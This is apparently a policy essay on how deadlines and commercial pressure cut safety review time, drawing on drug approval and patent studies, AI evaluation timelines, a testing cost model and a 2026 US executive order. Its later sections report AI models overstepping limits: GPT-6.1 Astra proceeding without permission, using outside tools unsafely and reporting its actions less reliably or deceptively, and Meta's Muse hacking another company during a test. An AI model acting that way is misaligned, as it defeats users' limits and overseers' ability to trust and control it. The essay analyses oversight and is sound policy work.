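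Approvals also rose before national holidays, but only in places that celebrate them. Only the United States had a surge in the week before Thanksgiving. China, Japan and South Korea had one before Lunar New Year, while the United States and the European Union did not. Formal targets can't easily explain this. The regulators' official review periods differ, none of the regulators seems to have a calendar-year quota, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a break or a new period.

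Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of harm afterwards, including hospitalisations and deaths. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reports twice the usual number for year-end approvals. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year, and drugs approved in those Decembers did even worse. So the rush seems most harmful when a deadline coincides with a backlog.

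Reports of harm are an imperfect measure, because widely used drugs generate more of them and doctors fail to report many cases. Cohen and colleagues ran a separate analysis of the US data that controlled for how widely patients used each drug. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. They acknowledge that a hurried approval could do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious.

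If Cohen and colleagues are right, reviewers would still rush without formal deadlines, because they would be left with whatever dates they or their managers care about.

### Patent examiners with less time

The clearest evidence that time pressure changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office, which allots examiners a number of hours for each application. They spend an average of 19 hours on each, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and arguing with the applicant. Each step up the pay scale reduces the allotment by 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

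Senior patent examiners get roughly half as much time to review an application as junior ones. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this reduction raises the share of applications an examiner grants by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, after controlling for years of experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious step.

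A higher grant rate isn't necessarily a mistake, because senior examiners might have been too strict when they were junior. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether the same inventors also obtained patents in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar rules but spend more on each application. After promotions that reduced examination time, inventors who received US patents succeeded less often in Europe and Japan, so the extra US patents were probably of lower quality.

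Time pressure led examiners to grant more patents, rather than to make more errors of every kind, because the law presumes that an application should be granted unless the examiner can state a reason to reject it. Finding a reason takes hours, while granting the patent requires almost no justification.

### Studies that found no harm

Two studies of the FDA found no sign that faster review had made drugs less safe. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* examined drugs introduced in the United States between 1992 and 2002. The length of the FDA's review had no association with serious adverse events once the analysis accounted for how novel a drug was and how soon it reached the US market after its launch abroad. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between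 drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed Carpenter's data, co-wrote that paper. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Schick and others as evidence that Carpenter's original findings may not be robust.

The first two studies don't directly contradict Carpenter, because they are about faster review in general. A review's length doesn't reliably show how rushed it was. The FDA might rush to approve a standard drug in month ten, yet approve a priority drug in month four without hurrying. The 1992 Act also funded many more reviewers, who may have improved most reviews while the deadlines made a few worse.

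A comparison of drugs from before and after the Act could also easily miss a problem confined to drugs approved near the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, about 24 of 314 drugs (7.6%) had severe problems. If the rate would have been 5% without deadlines, researchers would need roughly 1,400 drugs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2012 study's whole list has only 1,034 drugs, going back to 1950. A null result is still some evidence against a large decline in the safety of new drugs, which would be easier to detect, but it can't rule out a moderate increase in errors among about a quarter of them.

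### Whether the late approvals were harder cases

Difficult drug applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to be decided close to the deadline. If these drugs are also more likely to cause problems later, drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if their reviewers had been careful. The corrected percentages from 2008 can't rule out this explanation, because they compare two groups of drugs without adjusting for difficulty.

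The controls in the 2012 study adjust only for the kinds of difficulty that were recorded. Priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the disease are crude measures of how hard an application is to review, and the data don't include a reviewer's private doubts about a trial. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs from the two groups on characteristics likely to affect when the FDA approved them, but matching has the same limitation. They concede that an observational study can't eliminate every hidden difference.

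Their 2007 paper compares drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved just after it. This seems fairer because an application that takes 12 months should be similar to one that takes 13, but reviewers influence which side of the deadline a drug falls on. They may finish the straightforward applications in time and let the difficult ones run over, which would put harder cases in the comparison group and make rushing look less harmful than it is. The late drugs also get more scrutiny, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra time from the differences between the applications.

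Comparing drugs approved in the same months of review before and after the Act deals with the problem more directly. If drugs approved in months 11 and 12 are simply difficult, those approved in the same months before 1992, when there was no deadline, should have had similar problems after approval. Carpenter and colleagues report that a comparison of this kind supports their main result. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA's staff and the monitoring of drug safety also changed over those years.

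The surges in approvals before holidays are harder to explain by difficulty, because a drug's complexity doesn't depend on the date. Cohen and colleagues found that December approvals had not been under review for unusually long and were no more novel than others, which is evidence against regulators saving their hardest applications for December. The US data also don't show the surges of standard applications in February and priority ones in June that would be expected if companies timed their applications in the hope of a lax December review.

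The patent study answers the objection best. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within each technical field, so examiners don't start to receive better inventions when they are promoted. The study compares the same examiners before and after promotion, and some promotions raise pay without reducing the time allowed per application, which helps to separate the effect of time from the effect of seniority. However, the study measures a general shortage of time, not a rush before a particular date. The office checks examiners' quotas every two weeks, so they can spend longer on one application and make up the time on another.

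Deadlines probably make reviewers rush sometimes, and rushed reviewers probably make worse decisions. It is much less certain how much harm the FDA's deadlines did, and the threefold difference in Carpenter's corrected data is a weak basis for an estimate. The drug studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they miss any harm done when a rushed reviewer sends back a good drug. Patients who wait longer for that drug don't appear in any record of adverse effects.

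### How AI testing compares

AI evaluators' delays are also easier to notice than their mistakes. The developer knows at once if a report is late, but a dangerous ability that the evaluators missed may not be discovered for months, if ever. They may get even less feedback than drug reviewers, because patients and doctors have a reason to report a bad reaction, whereas someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack will want to hide it.

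Drug reviewers and AI evaluators also deal repeatedly with the same companies. The 2012 study found little sign that this matters for drugs. Each of a company's previous approvals was associated with about 3% higher odds of a black-box warning, but this was only marginally significant, and the other safety measures showed no clear link. But a drug company can't choose another regulator. Outside AI evaluators such as METR and SecureBio usually need the developer to invite them back for the next model, so they have more reason to worry about causing a delay.

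The FDA has months for a review and AI evaluators often have weeks, so a small setback takes up a larger share of an AI evaluator's time. Five lost days would be less than 2% of a ten-month drug review, but more than a quarter of the 18 days SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

A short review is even more vulnerable because the model can change during it. A drug's chemical stays the same during its review, and much of the late work concerns the label. An AI developer may still be altering the safeguards, as OpenAI was when it sent SecureBio new configurations a week before the final report. A rushed evaluator is most likely to cut short the retest of those changes because it comes last, even though it is the only test of the safeguards that will be released to the public.

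Unlike the FDA, most AI evaluators can't hold a product back. If they rush, they are more likely to skip tests, leave transcripts unread or reach a vague conclusion than to wrongly approve a product. They can be open about these shortcomings, as METR was about o1 in 2024. An evaluator that doesn't have to approve or reject anything may find it easier to admit what it doesn't know.

Under release by default, though, that admission won't stop a launch. The model is released unless someone finds a reason against it in time, much as a patent is granted unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. A maximum deadline can also put more pressure on an AI evaluator than the FDA's goals put on its reviewers, because the FDA can still decide whether to approve a drug after missing a date.

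The harm from a mistake in the review depends on how the developer releases the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the company can withdraw it or tighten its filters for every user within hours, which is much faster than getting a drug out of pharmacies and medicine cabinets. But somebody first has to notice the problem, and a user who has already obtained instructions for a weapon will still have them. If the company publishes the weights, it can't recall them, because people will already have made copies, so a rushed review is much more dangerous for a model with public weights.

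Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for rushed drug approvals that could also work for AI. One is to spread approvals more evenly over time. For AI, this would mean avoiding several review deadlines in the same week, especially before a holiday. The other is a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a busy period get a second review before final approval. Evaluators could do part of that second review after release if the model is hosted and the developer has to act on what they find, but they would have to finish it before release if the weights are public.

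Evaluators could also test directly whether they rush, using a design closer to the patent study than to the drug studies. Several comparable teams could examine the same model, with half randomly assigned 10 days and the other half 20. If the 10-day teams missed serious faults that the 20-day teams found, differences in difficulty between models could not explain the result.

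## How commercial pressure shortens the time allowed

A developer can keep all the tests on the schedule and still leave evaluators too little time to run them. Suppose it plans to finish training a model on 1 March, test it for 30 days and launch on 31 March. It announces the date, books a venue and tells its largest customers. Then training overruns and the final checkpoint isn't ready until 22 March. The developer keeps the launch date, which leaves evaluators nine days. If they need three days to get the model working in their tools and two to write the report, they have four days for testing, down from 25. The overrun has cut testing time by 84% without anyone at the company deciding to test less.

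When development runs late, companies cut testing time because testing comes last and customers can't see what was skipped. Customers notice a missing feature, but a safety report based on 60 runs may look much the same as one based on 300, even though 60 runs without a failure only put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%, compared with 1% for 300.

Short schedules affect retests the most. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the work before a release decision as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests. In the example, if evaluators find a fault on the seventh day, only two days remain to fix it and retest the model. By comparison, SecureBio spent a week retesting GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside evaluators can't easily insist on more time. NPR reports that, without uniform rules,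 they have less power than the companies they assess.

A developer could avoid the problem by announcing no date until the final checkpoint exists, or by promising to launch 30 days after the checkpoint is finished. But a flexible date is harder to market, and a rival may launch first. Whether the developer accepts these drawbacks depends on how much a day of delay costs it and how much of the possible harm it would have to pay for.

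### How long a firm would choose to test

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far a firm's best choice can be from everyone else's. Suppose an untested model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and t days of testing and repair reduce that chance to 0.05 × e^(−0.05t). Each day removes about 5% of the remaining risk, so the risk halves about every two weeks. The catastrophe would do $100 billion of harm, and each day of delay costs $20 million.

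In millions of dollars, the expected harm after t days is 100,000 × 0.05 × e^(−0.05t), or 5,000e^(−0.05t). Adding the cost of the delay gives the total:

C(t) = 5,000e^(−0.05t) + 20t

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where 250e^(−0.05t) = 20. The left side is the expected harm that one more day of testing prevents, and the right side is what that day costs, both in millions of dollars. The harm prevented starts at about $250 million a day and falls to $20 million at t = ln(250/20) ÷ 0.05, so testing is worth continuing for about 51 days.

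Suppose the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, because most victims would never recover their losses from it. One more day of testing then saves the firm only 25e^(−0.05t), so its best choice is ln(25/20) ÷ 0.05, or about 4 days. If a rival raises the cost of delay to $25 million a day, even the first day saves the firm no more than it costs, so the firm doesn't test at all. Counting all the harm, the best period at that higher cost is still ln(250/25) ÷ 0.05, or about 46 days.

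| Harm counted | Cost of a day's delay | Best testing time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $20 million | 51 days | 0.4% |
| The firm's tenth | $20 million | 4 days | 4% |
| All of it | $25 million | 46 days | 0.5% |
| The firm's tenth | $25 million | 0 days | 5% |

The rival shortens the best evaluation period by four and a half days for both the firm and society, which reduces the firm's to zero. The best period for society may be longer than 46 days, because some of the sales the firm loses go to the rival, so society loses less than the firm does.

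If the model were more dangerous and the harm doubled to $200 billion, the best period and the firm's choice would both increase by 14 days and stay 46 days apart. Making the firm bear more of the harm would narrow the gap considerably. If it bore half, it would choose about 37 days.

The calculation also suggests that a minimum testing period can do a lot of good even if its length isn't exactly right. At the original cost of delay, the firm tests for 4 days, and the expected harm and the delay together cost society about $4.1 billion. A 30-day minimum would reduce that to $1.7 billion, and the ideal 51 days would reduce it to $1.4 billion. At 90 days, the total would rise again to $1.9 billion. These figures assume that evaluators use the days and that the danger is as large as the calculation supposes.

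### What the calculation leaves out

The risk that a catastrophe would damage its reputation also gives a company a reason to test for longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a reputation for safety also spreads good practice. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Caution can also drive customers away. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei as saying that rivals sometimes use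 the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Liability also makes a firm bear more of the harm it causes, but only up to what it can pay and what victims can prove. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so it could in principle pay for $100 billion of harm. A start-up would go bankrupt before paying that much. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability intact. thezvi agrees, but doubts that liability is enough on its own.

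Companies also learn from releasing a model, and a company that can withdraw a faulty model quickly has less reason to find every fault beforehand. This reasoning is sound when the possible harms are small, but not when a fault could cause a catastrophe before anyone notices it.

Two other simplifications mean that 51 days may be too long. The calculation ignores what customers lose while they wait. If each day's delay cost society a total of $50 million, the best period would fall to about 32 days. The calculation also assumes that testing can eventually remove nearly all the risk. If a fifth of the original risk came from behaviour that the model shows only outside tests, the best period would be about 46 days, and the risk would never fall below 1%, however long testing lasted.

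### The week before GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest reported case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests. The company's leaders had set the date, and testing for catastrophic risks under a new protocol took only a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

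Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, said the staff had completed all the tests on a shorter timetable, but conceded that this was not the best way to do it and said the company was rethinking its approach.

These accounts are largely compatible, because a team can finish every item on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up on a strange result. The lack of a catastrophe afterwards doesn't show whether a week was enough, since a model with a 5% chance of causing one would still cause none 19 times out of 20.

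OpenAI released GPT-4o without its new voice feature, which many users had expected at launch, and delayed that feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way. A developer that splits a release this way can keep its launch date and still give evaluators more time with the riskiest new ability, as long as it can separate that ability from the rest of the product.

### From six months to a few days

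In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate the company's most powerful models. OpenAI had given testers up to six months with GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relayed that OpenAI might release o3 the following week, giving some testers less than a week with it. METR, however, had 15 days with o3.

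One person familiar with the o3 tests said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and that OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because there was more demand for it. Higher demand makes each day of delay cost more, so a firm would choose to test for less time. But a more capable model can also do more harm, so the firm should test for longer. In the calculation above, the best testing time doesn't change if the harm and the cost of delay both double. Growing demand therefore can't by itself justify cutting testing from months to days when the model is also more dangerous.

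Competition had also grown, and The Decoder reported that people involved in the testing said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. GPT-4 may also have needed more time because its evaluators had to invent many of their tests, so six months isn't necessarily the right standard for later models.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and allowed it to spend less time. The dispute is therefore about whether the tests were as good, since OpenAI did not really contest the anonymous accounts of shorter testing periods.

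OpenAI is right that better tools can justify fewer days. If automation doubled the rate at which testing reduces risk, the best period in the calculation, with all the harm counted, would fall from 51 days to 32, and the remaining risk would fall from 0.4% to 0.2%. But a single week would be the best period only if testing reduced risk about 15 times as fast as before. Such a speedup is conceivable for a standard set of questions that a company can run on many machines at once, but much less plausible for designing new tests, reading long transcripts, or retraining a model after testers find a fault.

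Faster testing should also make a hurried firm test for longer, because each day achieves more. At the doubled rate, the firm that bears a tenth of the harm would choose 9 days instead of 4. A company that automates its tests and then gives evaluators fewer days is probably also responding to something else, unless it was already testing for far longer than 4 days.

OpenAI also pointed out that there was no standard requirement for work such as further training on dangerous tasks, and said it followed best practices and documented its methods. That is a fair defence against a charge of rule-breaking, but the lack of a rule also explains how the time could shrink so much. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and that they were "all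 in a rush".

In December 2025, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a nearly competitive model with public weights and no published evidence of pre-release safety testing, though it may have tested the model privately. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, worried that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, because one more dangerous model adds less harm if others already exist. That argument holds only if the rival's model is about as dangerous, and Hashim thought DeepSeek's probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

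### Launches that companies put off

Developers sometimes let a launch date slip despite the commercial incentive to keep it. In early 2025, only days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team raised concerns that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told the staff to take whatever time they needed, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The model turned out to be less risky than they had feared.

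The delays of 2026 were longer. Most were the companies' own decisions, unlike the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the US government requested.

Constantin reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. It delayed the release because the first model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses in software. Meanwhile, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, so the delay was closer to a release condition than to a longer testing period.

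Amodei estimated that by restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave up a large part of a several-month lead over other companies' models. He wrote this in an October post on X defending Anthropic against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice. The security benefit was also temporary. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Even with the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

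OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled the release. It had aimed to launch the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI's internal tests found that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

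The faults were closely related to the qualities OpenAI wanted to sell. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up before finishing a task. A model that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also bypass those its user wanted to keep. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this as a choice between persistence and safe behaviour.

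The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than losing a whole generation of models would have. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Customers waited a few weeks beyond the October target for a better model. But OpenAI lost the chance to present the new model at its annual developer conference, held the day after the cancellation, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out.

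Anthropic's other delay came much earlier in a model's development. The company moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no security or safety incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects during the delay, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

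WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Its shares still rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, but that doesn't mean the delay cost nothing. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The delay's own effect could also easily have been too small to see. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier, six weeks would cost $840 million, less than 0.1% of a company worth $1.3 trillion.

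Starting pretraining later doesn't give evaluators more days with the finished model. If Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks and moves the launch back by the same amount, the testing period stays the same. If it keeps the original launch date and training takes as long as planned, evaluators lose six weeks, just as they lost three in the example at the start of this section. The delay does give them more time to prepare tests for the next model, and they benefit from better security if the company finishes those improvements before training starts.

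Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News reports that Amodei said setbacks in launching models, both inside the company and to customers, had led to "costly delays", but it gives no figure. The company had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its stock market debut, so it still had new products to sell during the pause.

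Meta also delayed its Muse model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns. In August, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked into another company during a cybersecurity test, after a misconfiguration gave it access to the internet. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this alongside similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed between July and September. The incidents may have made caution easier to justify for all these companies, since releasing a model that then caused another incident would have been very embarrassing. If so, some of the caution could fade once the public stops paying attention.

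### What outsiders can check

The reasons for a delay are harder to verify than the delay itself. Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't on general sale in April, and the partners could try it themselves. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi admits to taking Anthropic's word that the model was too dangerous to release, but finds the claim credible. Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many software flaws that the model found, and large technology and security companies had agreed to cooperate, so a bluff would have backfired quickly.

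Other observers suspected Anthropic was also short of computing power. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) pointed out that in early April the company had stopped letting subscribers use their Claude plans with outside agent software, and that an executive had described capacity as something to manage carefully. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate for its cyber tests, which would show how often Mythos reported a weakness that wasn't there. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was partly marketing.

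Both explanations could be true. Software companies got time to repair their products either way, but the motive matters for predicting what Anthropic will do next. A company that holds back a dangerous model because it lacks chips may release the next one promptly once it has enough.

OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra has a different kind of credibility, because companies rarely volunteer that a new product is more deceptive than the old one. But according to The Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, so readers couldn't judge how much worse it was or how strict OpenAI's standard had been. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. This outside evidence supports the general trend,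 but not the particular decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the hardest to check. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The best independent support is a document Anthropic filed with regulators on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company said it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed. But the filing doesn't show how long the delay would have been if, say, new equipment had arrived on time.

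To make such a delay easier to check, a developer could file its planned dates with an auditor before it knows whether it will keep them. The auditor could later compare those dates with records of how the company used its computers. Filing a hash, as Wang proposes for finished checkpoints, wouldn't work here because a model that hasn't been trained has no weights to hash. The METR researchers who work inside Anthropic might already have enough access to compare the dates with the records, but the company would have to agree to let them publish the result.

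### How many days each release gets

Commercial pressure would be easier to judge from how long evaluators had with each model than from any single delay. The public figures come mostly from individual evaluators and are too incomplete to compare developers. For OpenAI, they don't show a steady decline after the one week of testing for GPT-4o. METR had two to three weeks with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and 18 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

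Even that increase is weak evidence that OpenAI has become more generous, because GPT-6.2 Astra was a more dangerous model and needed a retest.

Developers could make the comparison much easier by publishing three dates for every release: when outside evaluators first had working access, when they received the version intended for launch, and when the company chose its launch date. SecureBio has published the first two for its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI published the third, outsiders could tell whether it chose 17 November after seeing how the tests were going, or whether the evaluators had to fit their work to a date already set.

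## Who should set the length of the review

In the United States, developers still decide how long testing lasts before they release a model. An evaluator, a standards body, a government agency or a legislature could decide instead. In 2026 the White House drafted a government review period of up to 90 days, then cut it to 30 after companies objected.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it concerns protecting computer systems against AI-assisted hacking, but section 3 covers unreleased models. That section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether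 a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The words "up to" make the 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gives the government three days still fits the description. The period also has no fixed starting point, because it counts back from a release date the developer picks. The order does not make release depend on what the government finds, and under Section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

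In the text, the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though many reports describe it as 30 days before public release. If the government gets a model on 1 July, the partners on 31 July and the public on 21 August, the public waits 51 days from the start of the review, even though the government used only its 30. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) warns that businesses that build on other companies' models could lose ground to competitors if the review delays their access to new capabilities.

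A classified test that measures only cyber capabilities determines which models the order covers. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. The director of the NSA sets the test's threshold after consulting other officials, and the NSA could move it without telling the public. Developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is over the threshold. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the definition of a covered model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. If the definition is too narrow, dangerous models escape review, and if it is too broad, the few people able to evaluate them run out of time.

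The order is also meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get the new model. Ferren points out that finding weaknesses is often much easier than getting everyone to install the repairs, particularly volunteer-run software projects, school districts and water treatment plants. A month might be enough to measure what a model can do but far too short for a water plant to fix the weaknesses it finds. The time needed for repairs is therefore a poor guide to how long evaluators need.

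The period may be too short even for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an insufficient review period among the possible gaps in the order, along with developers declining to take part and criteria that cover too few models. It also notes that the order relies on existing funding.

### How 90 days became 30

The unsigned May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, is nearly identical to the final order. The only substantive change in section 3 is from 90 days to 30. Smaller changes include adding the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult. The draft already contained the clause against licensing.

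Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had objected to the order. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

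It is less clear who else intervened. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president declined to sign the order, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

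Sacks's arguments apply to a review of any length, but companies also objected specifically to the 90 days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they worried about product delays. According to Puresource News, several executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share a model that far before release. This second complaint has some merit. SecureBio received the launch-candidate configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra only 11 days before the public release, so a government tester who started 90 days before release would often have to begin with an early checkpoint.

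An industry source also asked whether a company that had given a model to the US government for 90 days could let allied countries test it during that time. If allies had to wait, a developer that also gave AISI 30 days would need 120 days in total. The obvious remedy is to let both governments test at the same time, which doesn't require a shorter period.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, raised the objection about capacity. He pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six reviews in progress at any time if each took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. Shorter reviews are one way to reduce the load, but the government could also hire more evaluators or cover fewer models.

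Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that some in the industry pushed for a much shorter period, as little as 14 days.

Two legal scholars, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), gave the fullest defence of the 90-day draft in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They conceded that 90 days is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving race, since a company that takes part launches later than one that doesn't. They also admitted that officials who helped choose the trusted partners would be able to favour some firms over others. But they thought the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks justified accepting these drawbacks. They argued that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and that it would write rules in a panic after a serious attack. This is a good argument for a settled period,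 but it doesn't show that the period should be 90 days instead of 45.

The order had other supporters, though they too said little about the length of the review. OpenAI reportedly backed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had privately expressed alarm at how slowly AI policy was moving, according to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. More than 60 of Trump's political allies had signed a letter asking him to go further, by testing and approving powerful models before release. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block them. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI.

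WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how the order came back. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials that the White House couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. Bessent revived the proposal with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Trump felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, so he approved the proposal on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone.

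So the White House settled on a review length that companies would tolerate. WIRED's account doesn't mention anyone calculating how long the tests or repairs would take. That length is much closer to the 14 days that some companies wanted than to the draft's 90. It may still be reasonable, since SecureBio did useful work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days, but the negotiation isn't evidence that it is.

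### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but wouldn't disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that AI firms had not yet seen the details and that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

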